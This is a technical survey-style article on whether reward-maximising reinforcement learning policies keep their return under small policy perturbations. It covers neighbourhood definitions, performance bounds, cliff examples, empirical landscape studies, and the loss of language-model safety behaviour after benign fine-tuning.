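# Reward stability under policy perturbation: do reward-maximising solutions stay good when the policy changes slightly?

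## Policies, rewards and what counts as a nearby policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The goal of training is normally just to find the policy with the highest expected reward. Reward stability under policy perturbation means that the expected reward stays high when this policy shifts slightly, through a mechanical fault, numerical noise, tampering or further training. Whether it does depends on which shifts count as slight, and researchers have defined this in several ways that disagree, sometimes widely.

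A delivery robot is at a fork in a corridor. Its state is its position and sensor readings, and its actions are left and right. Left leads to the charging dock and earns a reward of 1, while right leads to a dead end and earns 0. A policy here is a pair of probabilities, such as 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, and the return of that policy, its expected total reward, is 0.9. Most tasks run over many steps, so the rewards add up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines the return in a form equivalent to J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

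The nominal return is the return of the policy exactly as training left it. Single-point maximisation chooses the π with the highest J(π), so it judges each policy only by its own return. At the fork, it yields a policy that always goes left, with a nominal return of 1. The calculation does not include what would happen if the robot occasionally went right.

Lambert describes how a language model fits the same scheme with a few changes. The prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. The model produces the response in tokens (words or fragments of words), so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. There is usually only one step, because the response does not determine the next prompt, and implementations usually leave out discounting. The reward comes from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check, such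 as whether a mathematical answer is right. The return is then the expected reward of a response, averaged over prompts.

Reward training starts from a model that already writes competently, called the reference policy. The current model samples several responses to a prompt, the reward model or the checker scores them, and the optimiser raises the probability of the responses that scored well and lowers the probability of the others. The optimiser maximises the expected reward minus β·KL(π || reference), where KL, defined below, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each response's reward with the average for its group, the responses sampled for the same prompt. If four responses to one question earn 1,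 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns these into about 1.73 and −0.58. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments a group held 64 responses and β was 0.04. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, leave out the division, and *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) leaves out the KL penalty to allow more exploration. In every variant the responses come from the current policy or a recent copy of it, so the scores again measure one policy and not the ones near it.

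### Where perturbations come from

A policy perturbation is any change from the trained policy π to another policy, Q. Its causes differ in how large a change they produce and, more importantly, in whether anything directs that change.

Errors in execution are the oldest concern. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu et al., 2023) gives the examples of a robot with noisy or failing actuators and a patient who refuses, forgets or overdoses on a medicine that a policy recommended. Actuator noise is random, and forgotten doses mostly are too, but refusals may not be, because patients have reasons for refusing that may apply only to particular drugs. Exploration, in which the agent deliberately tries actions that look inferior in order to learn about them, is random by design, and the agent's designers control its rate.

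Noise in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is random too. Compression, which stores those numbers at lower precision, is repeatable rather than random, but its errors aren't aimed at any outcome. The policy can also change while the weights stay the same. Language-model training commonly uses one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute the updates, as Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. Both programs load the same weights but round differently. In BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, and in the older FP16 it is about 1.001. The rounding errors accumulate from token to token, so the programs end up with two different policies instead of the one intended. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026)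 found positions in a text where the two programs disagreed about the most probable token. Some generation programs also compress their working memory to run faster, which widens the mismatch, as *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out.

Training maximises the return of one policy, but users interact with another, and the weights that are best for the first may not be best for the second. Qi and colleagues call this consequence of the mismatch the deployment gap. With fixed weights, the gap can be very small. A 1.5-billion-parameter model they tested on a set of competition problems scored 62.4 per cent in BF16, 63.1 per cent in FP16 and 62.4 per cent in the more precise FP32. The mismatch does clearer harm during training, where it biases the updates and can lead to collapse.

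In tampering, an adversary chooses the perturbation because it lowers the return. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, includes one in which a second robot arm obstructs the first. The equivalent for a language model is an attacker who retrains it to remove its safeguards.

Later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) is a third kind of perturbation, distinct from noise and attacks. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models to be safe and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, and the safety reward fell, although nobody had tried to lower it. An optimiser drives the change, so it isn't noise, but the optimiser's objective doesn't include the original reward, so it isn't an attack either. The average return over nearby policies is a sensible summary for noise, and the lowest return is sensible for an attack. The lowest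 return is also a safe figure for fine-tuning, but it may be much too pessimistic.

### Four neighbourhoods

A neighbourhood is the set of policies that a perturbation could reach, and the worst-case return is the lowest return of any policy in it. Most papers define the neighbourhood in one of four ways. In the formulas, s is the state and the dot stands for any action.

The mixture neighbourhood contains every policy of the form

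Q(· | s) = (1 − a) π(· | s) + a π′(· | s),

where π′ may be any policy at all. With probability a, something else picks the action. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, whose action-robust decision processes build on this set, compare it to a sudden push. A skipped dose fits as well. The probability applies afresh at each step, so with a = 0.1 a ten-step task has a 65 per cent chance of at least one interruption. What the mixture misses is a slight and constant bias, because nine actions in ten still come out exactly as the policy intended.

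For that, Tessler and colleagues shift the action itself. If the policy picks a steering angle or a motor force b, the machine carries out

(1 − a) b + a b′,

where b′ is the adversary's choice. This is the same as adding a disturbance of limited size to b. They liken it to a constant interfering force, such as the extra weight of a robot heavier than the one in training. It leaves out the rare total loss of control that the mixture captures. It also needs actions that are numbers. Nothing lies a tenth of the way from one token to another, so for language models the definition has no direct use.

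Distances between output distributions work for any kind of action. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of actions:

TV(Q, π) = ½ Σ |Q(y) − π(y)|,

with the sum running over all actions y. A total variation ball of radius ε contains every Q within distance ε of π in each state. Liu and colleagues point out that each mixture with weight a lies inside the total variation ball of radius a. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is

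KL(Q || π) = Σ Q(y) ln( Q(y) / π(y) ).

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. Sabbaghi and colleagues put the fine-tuned policy Q first and the policy they want to protect, π, second, and require KL(Q || π) ≤ ρ, where ρ is the radius of the ball around π.

Papers use the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" inconsistently, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Sabbaghi and colleagues call KL(Q || π) the forward KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) calls KL(π || base) the reverse KL, although the newer model comes first in both formulas. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) instead measures from an ideal policy, and under its definitions ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL and reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL. The KL penalty in reward training limits how far π has moved from the reference policy, whereas the KL ball limits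 how far Q may later move from π. A small value of one does not guarantee a small value of the other.

A ball around the output distribution is the natural model of later fine-tuning, which can change every probability a little. Reinforcement learning often limits the KL explicitly, and supervised training tends to limit it through small steps and early stopping. Sabbaghi and colleagues also measured it in their runs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the KL from the base model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task, determines how much the model forgets. But the ball doesn't describe how training would reach a given point in it. It includes policies no plausible fine-tuning run would produce, and in the direction KL(Q || π) it excludes some that a broken motor would produce immediately.

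The last neighbourhood is a ball in parameter space. If θ stands for all the weights, the ball contains every policy with weights θ + δ where the length of δ is at most ρ. Methods that seek flatness, meaning that the return falls little under such a step, usually use this set. It models weight noise, compression and very short fine-tuning runs. The choice of length measure matters. Rounding that moves each of seven billion weights by at most 0.001 can produce a change with a Euclidean length of up to about 84. The ball excludes changes outside the weights, such as failing actuators and the mismatch that Qi and colleagues describe, where the distance in parameter space is exactly zero.

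### The same policy in each neighbourhood

The table below shows the differences for the robot at the fork. Its return equals its probability of going left, so the lower end of each range is the worst-case return. The starting policy goes left with probability 0.9 in one column and always goes left in the other.

| Neighbourhood | Size | Left at 0.9 | Left at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | a = 0.1 | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.90 to 1 |
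| Total variation ball | 0.1 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| KL ball, Q first | 0.044 | 0.80 to 0.98 | 1 only |
| KL ball, π first | 0.044 | 0.79 to 0.97 | 0.96 to 1 |
| Parameter ball | 1 | 0.0004 to nearly 1 | does not arise |

A KL radius of 0.044 is just large enough for the ball with Q first to reach down to 0.80, as the total variation ball does. The output-based definitions therefore roughly agree for the 0.9 policy, but they disagree for the policy that always goes left. A KL ball with Q first contains only that policy, however large its finite radius, because the term Q(y) ln(Q(y)/π(y)) is infinite when π(y) = 0 and Q(y) > 0. In general, every policy in such a ball is a reweighting of actions that π already takes. The deterministic policy that single-point maximisation yields at the fork would therefore count as perfectly stable, with a worst-case return of 1, even though a sticking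 wheel that sends the robot right one time in ten reduces the return to 0.9. With the opposite order, KL(π || Q), Q can add new actions but cannot drop any action that π takes.

This problem rarely arises in its exact form for language models, because the function that turns their scores into probabilities never gives an exact zero, but sampling can reintroduce zeros. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists top-p sampling, which discards the least probable tokens before drawing, among the sources of mismatch. If top-p sampling removes the right turn from the 0.9 policy, the KL of the deployed policy from the trained one is 0.105, while the KL of the trained policy from the deployed one is infinite.

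If the original model gives a response any probability above zero, making that response more likely adds only a finite KL, which may be smaller than expected. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a certain prompt with probability one in a billion. Raising that to one half produces a KL of about 9.7 on that prompt. Sabbaghi and colleagues limit the average KL over prompts rather than the KL on each one, because fine-tuning changes a model most on the prompts it trains on. If only one prompt in a hundred changes this much and the rest stay the same, the average is just under 0.1. A small average KL therefore allows a large change of behaviour on a rare kind of prompt. The KL of a whole response is also the sum of the expected contributions of its tokens, so 0.05 per token comes to 15 over a response of 300 tokens.

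The parameter row comes from a robot whose policy has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The robot goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = θ₁ + 10θ₂, so setting θ₁ = 2.197 and θ₂ = 0 gives 0.9. From there, a step of length 1 that lowers θ₁ reduces the probability to 0.77. A step of the same length that lowers θ₂ reduces it to 0.0004, and the robot almost never finds the dock. Raising θ₁ by 0.995 while lowering θ₂ by 0.0995 is also a step of length 1, but it leaves the probability unchanged. A radius in parameter space therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in behaviour. Expressing the same policy with θ₂ in different units can change the worst case within the same radius, which cannot happen with total variation or KL. The last column has no entry because this formula never reaches a probability of 1.

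Shifts of the action do not fit into the table, because they change the actions and leave the probabilities alone. Let −1 be hard left and +1 hard right, and let a = 0.1. An adversary who always pushes right turns the robot's −1 into −0.8. The return stays at 0.9 if any negative angle takes the robot to the dock, but it falls to zero if the doorway requires −0.9 or sharper. This small push is a move of 0.9 in total variation, since nine-tenths of the probability now sits on an angle that the policy never used, and the KL is infinite in both directions. The contrast would be weaker for a policy that already spreads its steering over a range of angles. Still, for machines with fine controls, a disturbance that an engineer would call minor can be very large in an output distance that ignores how close two actions are.

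### Changes to the world, the senses and the reward

Robustness in reinforcement learning covers more than perturbed policies. Gu and colleagues classify disruptions by whether they affect the state or reward the agent observes, the action it carries out, or the environment, which includes both how the world responds and the true reward. Only a disruption of the action is directly a policy perturbation. The categories are less distinct than this classification suggests, as Lambert's first example, a thermostat, shows. It turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise, and it earns a reward whenever the room is within two degrees of 70.

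Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on below 70 degrees, and its sensor reads three degrees too high. The thermostat follows the same rule, but the heater now comes on only below a true temperature of 67, so it stays off between 67 and 70, where it used to be on. As a function of the true temperature, the policy has changed by a total variation distance of 1 in that range and is the same elsewhere. Perturbing observations is in this sense a restricted way of perturbing the policy, since it can only substitute actions that the policy takes under some other reading.

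Opening a window changes the environment rather than the policy. The thermostat acts exactly as before, but the return falls because the room cools faster. Tessler and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal against the mixture neighbourhood is also optimal against a set of altered environments, in which the world responds with probability a as though another policy had acted. Theory about uncertain dynamics therefore covers the mixture case. But perturbing the policy cannot reproduce every change in the environment. If an open window on a freezing night makes the room lose heat faster than it ever did with the heater off, no pattern of switching the heater can have the same effect. Sabbaghi and colleagues use this distinction to define their problem, since work on robust decision processes usually perturbs the environment and they perturb the policy.

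An uncertain reward changes neither the behaviour nor the world. If the occupants prefer 66 degrees, the thermostat still heats the room as before, but it has been rewarded for reaching the wrong temperature. The training signal is then a proxy reward, one that may differ from what the designers want. The return computed from it can stay constant across nearby policies while the occupants remain too warm. A corrupted reward signal can also change the policy, but only while the agent is still learning from it.

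A policy that is robust to one of these disruptions is not automatically robust to the others. Gu and colleagues say current robust policies are fragile partly because each is usually designed to withstand a single kind of disruption, often with a test environment built for that kind.

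## Whether a reward maximum has good neighbours

Single-point maximisation ranks policies only by nominal return. Two policies with the same nominal return can have neighbours with very different returns. The ranking doesn't account for this difference, so training may select a policy whose neighbours perform badly.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weak, since the lack of a guarantee doesn't make failure likely. Its premises can also fail. Sometimes the nominal return already includes the reward lost to slips, because the policy makes random moves while it trains. In other tasks, the return changes too slowly with the policy for a nearby policy to be much worse. No neighbour of a maximum has a higher return, so any perturbation that changes the return must lower it.

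### Two routes past a cliff

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short one pays 10 but runs for ten steps beside a cliff, and a fall pays −100. The long one pays 8, and slips there are harmless. If the robot makes a fatal slip with probability p at each step of the short route, it survives all ten steps with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, so the return of the short route is

10(1 − p)¹⁰ − 100[1 − (1 − p)¹⁰] = 110(1 − p)¹⁰ − 100.

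| Fatal slip per step | Chance of a fall | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.9 | 8 |
| 0.18% | 1.8% | 8.0 | 8 |
| 1% | 9.6% | −0.5 | 8 |
| 2% | 18.3% | −10.1 | 8 |

Single-point maximisation selects the short route because its return is 10, compared with 8 for the alternative. A policy that slips one time in a hundred is very close to the selected policy by most measures, but its return is below zero.

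The numbers favour the argument because the penalty for a fall is so large compared with the two points at stake. If the reward for a fall were −10, the routes would tie at a slip rate of about 1 per cent. The source of the slips matters too. An adversary who controls one step in a hundred would always step off the edge, so p would be 1 per cent, whereas a random move in one of four directions goes over the edge only a quarter of the time. With the original penalty, the short route is still the better choice when p is below 0.18 per cent, so a maximum with bad neighbours can be the right policy if the robot rarely ends up at one of them.

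Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* has a similar, well-known example called the cliff walk. An agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns with a cliff along the bottom edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent explores by picking a random move one time in ten. The book compares two learning algorithms on this grid, Q-learning and Sarsa. Q-learning (where Q stands for the value of an action, not the perturbed policy Q) values each move as though the best move always followed it. Sarsa uses the move the agent actually makes next, including random ones. Q-learning learns the 13-step path along the edge, while Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid.

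On the edge, the agent has a 2.5 per cent chance per step of falling off through a random move, or about 22 per cent over ten steps. In the book's graph, Q-learning therefore settles near −50 per episode and Sarsa near −25, even though Q-learning has found the best path for an agent that never moves at random. If the random moves are gradually reduced to zero, both algorithms learn the path along the edge.

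Sarsa maximises return with no explicit robustness objective, but it estimates the return of a policy that makes random moves, so falls lower its estimate for the edge path. This is the clearest case of single-point maximisation finding good neighbours. It protects only against the kind of perturbation present in training, at roughly the same rate. Training a language model on sampled responses likewise protects against sampling noise, since an unlucky token lowers the training reward, but not against later fine-tuning, which never happens while the reward is being maximised.

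### How much a small change can cost

A standard result, the performance difference lemma, limits how bad the neighbours can be. For a trained policy π and a perturbed policy Q,

J(Q) − J(π) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where Q chooses all the actions. A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s: the return from taking a once and following π afterwards, minus the return from following π throughout.

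To see why, let Q choose the first t actions of a run and π the rest. When t = 0, the return is J(π), and as t grows, it approaches J(Q). Raising t by one replaces one of π's actions with one of Q's, which changes the return by the advantage of Q's action, discounted by γᵗ. Adding up these changes gives the lemma.

A bound follows in three steps. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, so that every return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and let Q stay within total variation distance ε of π in every state. The advantages of π's own actions average to zero, so Q can gain or lose only through the probability it has moved from some actions to others. It has moved at most ε, and each unit moved changes the return by at most 1/(1 − γ), so one step contributes at most ε/(1 − γ). The discounted sum over all steps multiplies this by another 1/(1 − γ):

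|J(Q) − J(π)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ)².

In a one-step choice γ is 0, and moving 1 per cent of the probability lowers the return by at most 0.01. So for one-step tasks there is little reason to worry about bad neighbours, as long as the distance is small. At γ = 0.9 the same change can lower the return by a tenth of its largest possible value. At γ = 0.99 the bound on the loss equals the largest possible return, 100, so it rules out no loss when ε is 1 per cent or more.

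Actual losses can come close to the bound. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until a slip permanently ends its income. At γ = 0.99, a slip rate of 0.1 per cent reduces its return from 100 to 91, a loss of 9 where the bound allows 10. A slip rate of 1 per cent reduces the return to about 50. The two-route example comes even closer to its bound. Without discounting, ten steps with 110 points at stake give a bound of 10 × p × 110 = 1,100p. At a slip rate of 0.1 per cent, the bound is 1.1 and the actual loss is 1.095.

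The loss is smaller in most tasks, because most mistakes are reversible. If π is optimal and no single wrong action, followed by a return to π, reduces the return by more than d, the same derivation limits the loss to εd/(1 − γ). For example, if a wrong turn in an open hall loses a robot two points, the robot would lose at most 2 of its 100 points at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 per cent. So a reward maximum has good neighbours when the policy can recover from any one mistake with little loss of return, and it may have bad ones when a single mistake is irreversible. The nominal return does not distinguish these cases.

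Small changes to a language model at each token can add up to a large change in the response, even if the whole response is treated as one action, as in the safe one-step case. If two models differ by total variation δ at every token, the probability that their responses diverge somewhere in T tokens can be as high as 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ. With δ = 0.1 per cent, this is 9.5 per cent over 100 tokens and 63 per cent over 1,000. Bounds based on KL become uninformative after fewer tokens. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), no longer limits TV once the KL of the response reaches 2. Sabbaghi and colleagues measured a KL of 0.3 per token in fine-tuned models, and at that level the response reaches 2 within seven tokens.

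These figures are upper bounds on the damage, which is usually far smaller. A response that diverges at the fortieth token may be a paraphrase with the same reward, and a model can correct a wrong step in a calculation. Qi and colleagues, for example, measured nearly equal scores across number formats, so many tiny differences had almost no net effect. The mathematics does not guarantee that other perturbations will be as harmless.

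### Corners and smooth peaks

How fast the loss shrinks as the perturbation shrinks depends on the kind of maximum. Suppose a robot steers at an angle b and earns 1 − b², so that driving straight is best. An error of 0.1 lowers the return by 0.01, and an error of 0.01 lowers it by only 0.0001. The loss grows with the square of the error because the slope of the return is zero at the peak, as it must be at any smooth maximum with room to move on all sides. Maximising reward therefore provides some stability on its own, at least against very small errors.

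For changes in probability, by contrast, the loss can be first order, meaning that it shrinks only in proportion to the change. If the robot at the fork always goes left, moving 1 per cent of the probability to the right lowers the expected reward by 0.01, and moving 0.1 per cent lowers it by 0.001. This policy is at a corner of the set of policies, where it can move only inwards, and the slope at a corner needn't be zero. Maxima in this set are usually at corners, which are the deterministic policies. At least one deterministic policy is optimal in any task with finitely many states and actions where the agent can observe the state. The short route has such a corner, with a slope of 1,100 points per unit of slip probability.

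The optimum can also jump from one corner to another when the reward changes. For a robot that never slips, raising the long route's reward from 9.99 to 10.01 would switch the optimum from the short route to the long one, while barely changing the best achievable return. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) analyses when the map from rewards to optimal policies is continuous and when it jumps like this. Reward stability is a separate question, because it keeps the reward fixed and changes the policy.

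A language model or any other network with a softmax output never reaches a corner, and near one the effect of a small change depends on whether it is made to the probabilities or to the weights. If the two-weight robot in the fork example goes left about 99.995 per cent of the time, lowering θ₁ by 1 reduces the return by less than 0.0001, but lowering θ₂ by 1 reduces it by about half.

Larger networks have this unevenness too. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) tested two common algorithms on twelve simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. They were proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which removes the incentive for large changes to the action probabilities in an update, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards randomness. The training loss curved strongly in a few directions in weight space and hardly at all in the rest, and the gradients lay mainly in those few directions.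 These results describe the training loss, which is a stand-in for the return.

If the return is also steep in only a few directions, further training can reduce it far more than random noise of the same size. For example, a policy with 10,000 weights might lose 50d² of return after a step of length d in one steep direction, and nothing after a step in any perpendicular direction. On average, a random step of length d has a ten-thousandth of its squared length in the steep direction, so the average loss is 0.005d². A training update of the same length straight along the steep direction loses ten thousand times as much. A test with random noise could therefore rate the policy as stable even though further training could sharply reduce its return. How often a new task's gradient points in a direction that is steep for the old reward has to be measured.

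Keeping a policy somewhat random during training may help. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten PPO models at each of five strengths of an entropy bonus, a reward for acting randomly. The tasks were chaotic physical systems. They report that the bonus made policies more robust to noise in their observations, and they relate this to how sharply action probabilities change with the policy's weights. The explanation may be partly the same as for Sarsa, since a policy that has to act somewhat randomly gets less reward during training when its random actions turn out badly.

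### Measurements around trained policies

Researchers have also measured the neighbourhoods directly, mostly for simulated robots and video games. Training seldom reaches an exact maximum, so these studies are evidence more about what single-point maximisation produces in practice than about its ideal result.

Rahn, D’Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, provide the most direct test of whether policies with the same return can differ in how good their neighbours are. They took 600 policies from runs of PPO, SAC and TD3, with 20 random seeds per algorithm and ten checkpoints per seed. From each policy they made 1,000 separate single updates, each with a different batch of data, and measured the return after each one. The simulator and the policies were deterministic, so only the update could change the return.

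Policies with similar average returns differed widely in how much the return varied after a single update. For some it varied little, but for others, up to roughly one update in ten reduced the return to less than half its most common value. In a hopping task, a policy with an upright gait was stable, while one that earned a similar return with a curved, sometimes faster gait was prone to falling. An ordinary training step is a mild perturbation that isn't chosen to lower the return, so these drops are much stronger evidence of instability than drops under a worst-case perturbation would be.

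Rahn and colleagues then paired successful and failing runs from the same neighbourhood to see how the bad neighbours failed. They found that both runs collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. The simulated walker fell, which ended its episode. The simulated cheetah, whose episodes don't end early, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. The horizon bound matters in cases like these, where a single mistake can lose a lot of reward.

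A policy can also leave a noisy neighbourhood. When Rahn and colleagues mixed the weights of two policies from the same training run in varying proportions, the return almost never collapsed, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated the two. It often collapsed when the policies came from different runs. A straight path in weight space can therefore lead from a noisy policy to a more stable one from the same run with a similar return. The researchers moved policies in that direction by estimating the worst returns around the new policy before accepting each update, and rejecting the update if those returns had become appreciably worse. Forty gradient steps with this rule reduced the frequency of bad outcomes more than forty without it. The drawback is that each update needs many trial runs.

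In an earlier study, *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted the return around PPO policies in 27 environments to see whether the direction of training is especially dangerous. In random directions, the easy control tasks had broad peaks, often as wide as the plot, while video games with rare rewards had flat or spiky surfaces. Along the policy gradient, the direction that should raise the return fastest, they found what they call cliffs in almost every environment. At a cliff, the return holds steady or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply.

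A cliff can be an artefact of the plot, because any peak looks steep if the horizontal axis covers enough distance, and Sullivan and colleagues scaled the random and gradient directions differently. They therefore also tested whether cliffs affected learning. They chose 12 checkpoints with cliffs and 12 without, trained briefly from each, and compared the returns before and after, with ten trials per checkpoint. Under A2C, an older algorithm without PPO's limit on updates, the average return at the cliff checkpoints fell in all eight settings, by between 0.3 and 8.5 per cent. At the other checkpoints it rose in seven of the eight. Under PPO the average return changed by no more than 0.4 per cent at either kind of checkpoint. These results suggest that the cliffs are real but the average losses are modest. They do not show whether PPO avoids cliffs or barely changes the policy in so short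 a time.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, study systems in which two runs that start almost together separate exponentially, with a gap that grows like e^(λt) after t steps. Discounting scales the reward at step t by γᵗ. When λ is larger than −ln γ, the gap grows faster than the discount shrinks, and the return may be worse than steep at a given point, with no defined slope there. At γ = 0.99, λ exceeds this threshold when the gap grows by more than about 1 per cent per step.

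Wang and colleagues use a version of the performance difference lemma to show that, above this threshold, a small change in the weights changes the return by at most a constant times the size of that change raised to the power −ln γ/λ. If the gap doubles every ten steps, the power is 0.145, so shrinking the weight change by a factor of 1,000 shrinks the bound by a factor of less than three. The second-order argument for smooth peaks does not apply in such a landscape.

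This is consistent with the bound of ε/(1 − γ)², which holds for every task with bounded rewards, because the two results measure distance differently. As with the small push on the robot's steering, even a tiny shift in a deterministic policy's angle counts as a total variation of 1. The bound then doesn't rule out any change in return, so the return can vary as irregularly as the physics allows.

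Wang and colleagues note that their result doesn't hold if the state space is finite, or if episodes have a fixed length and the physics is differentiable, because the return is then smooth. These exceptions cover many practical tasks, but a smooth function can still be very steep. A gap that grows by 1 per cent per step becomes about 21,000 times larger over 1,000 steps. Real simulations also break the differentiability condition. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) points out that the common practice of ending an episode when a humanoid robot falls adds further discontinuities.

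Policies can be this sensitive even when they aren't trained to maximise reward. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks by behaviour cloning, in which the learner copies an expert's actions and never sees a reward. They made the task as easy as they could, with deterministic physics, a deterministic expert and 1,000 expert runs of 1,000 steps each. The error in predicting the expert's next action fell smoothly, but the reward over full runs fluctuated widely, even from one update to the next.

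Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the training set-up. Larger networks, different architectures and standard regularisation didn't remove the swings. Smaller learning rates and larger batches reduced them but slowed training, and averaging the weights over recent updates worked best. An action that is slightly off changes the next state, which changes the next action. This feedback loop therefore accounts for at least part of the fragility that the landscape studies found, so not all of it comes from single-point maximisation. But the experiment does illustrate how poorly a one-step score predicts the return of nearby policies.

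Other measurements are more reassuring. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compared two ways of controlling simulated bodies over episodes of 1 to 20 seconds. Planning a fixed sequence of forces in advance gave landscapes that became rougher with longer episodes, while training a policy gave almost spherical optima. This is probably because a policy reads the state at every step and can correct errors, which a fixed plan can't do. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) found that landscapes also vary strongly between environments, so a result for a walking robot may not carry over to a balancing pole.

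Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) confirmed the main finding in *Moments Matter*, repeating the single-update measurement on four simulated robots with ten seeds each. Under PPO, the standard deviation of the return after one update ranged from 106 for the ant to 799 for the walker. They then changed PPO's training to penalise frequent extreme outcomes (heavy tails) in the predicted returns. The standard deviation fell from 799 to 196 for the walker and from 234 to 58 for the hopper, at comparable returns, but rose from 265 to 413 for the cheetah. The noise in a neighbourhood evidently depends on the training method as well as the task, and a change that reduces it for one robot can increase it for another.

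Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, compared PPO with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies score many randomly perturbed copies of a network and move the network towards the better ones, so they optimise an average score over neighbours. The paper measured the width of a neighbourhood as the size of random weight change, relative to the weights, at which half of the perturbed policies no longer solve the task. Evolution strategies had wider neighbourhoods than PPO in every setting, as expected if counting neighbours towards the score improves them. The scoring may not be the only cause, because the two methods differ in other ways and the tasks changed during training, which hampers PPO in particular.

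Nisioti and colleagues also measured PPO's neighbourhoods along the updates it makes, and found them as narrow there as in random directions. This fits poorly with the plots of Sullivan and colleagues, in which the return often changed much faster along the gradient. Sullivan's comparison had its scaling problem and Nisioti's used a different measure, so it remains unclear whether training directions are unusually dangerous. The cheetah is again an exception to the general pattern, as PPO reached higher returns on it than evolution strategies did, even when the task never changed. A method that averages over neighbours can miss good solutions that are finely tuned.

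### Language models after harmless fine-tuning

For language models, the best-documented bad neighbours are the policies that ordinary fine-tuning produces. Sabbaghi and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 and 2024 that found that such fine-tuning weakens behaviour the model learned earlier, and their own experiment relates the damage to how far the model moved.

One study trained five models for safety with GRPO, four from the Qwen2.5 family with 3 to 32 billion parameters and one Mistral model. It then fine-tuned each on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without any penalty for moving away from the starting model. The fine-tuning runs varied the learning rate by a factor of 60, made one or two passes through the data, and were done with and without LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full network. The safety reward fell as the per-token KL from the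 starting model grew, and larger models lost less of it.

Most of the runs stayed within 0.3 per token. Around that level, the helpfulness reward dropped sharply in all the models, which Sabbaghi and colleagues take as the start of overfitting. Safety was therefore lost even within a range that a developer might well regard as normal, not only under careless training that ruins a model in general. No one searched for the worst policy in that range, so a deliberate attack could presumably do more harm at the same distance.

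The experiment is weaker evidence about the cause. Safety and KL move together across the runs, but a higher learning rate or a second pass affects both, and a model might forget its safety training however it was trained. Showing that single-point maximisation is responsible requires comparing models that differ only in the objective of their safety training. Sabbaghi and colleagues made this comparison and found that the models trained for robustness kept more of their safety, which counts in favour of the explanation.

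It is less clear how much of the evidence from robots applies to language models. Block and colleagues extended their work on weight averaging to text generation, but only in a preliminary study. Evolution strategies had the widest neighbourhoods in control tasks, but Nisioti and colleagues describe the existing studies of language-model fine-tuning as inconclusive on whether evolution strategies forget less than reinforcement learning.

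## The max-min criterion and its alternatives

The max-min criterion scores each policy by its worst-case return and chooses the policy with the highest score. If N(π) is the neighbourhood of π, the rule is

max over π of [ min over Q in N(π) of J(Q) ].

The max-min criterion defines a two-move, zero-sum game. The designer commits to a policy π, and an adversary who knows π then replaces it with the policy in N(π) that has the lowest return. In the two-route example, an adversary who directs the robot's slips makes every slip beside the cliff fatal, so the long route becomes the max-min choice at a slip rate of about 0.18 per cent.

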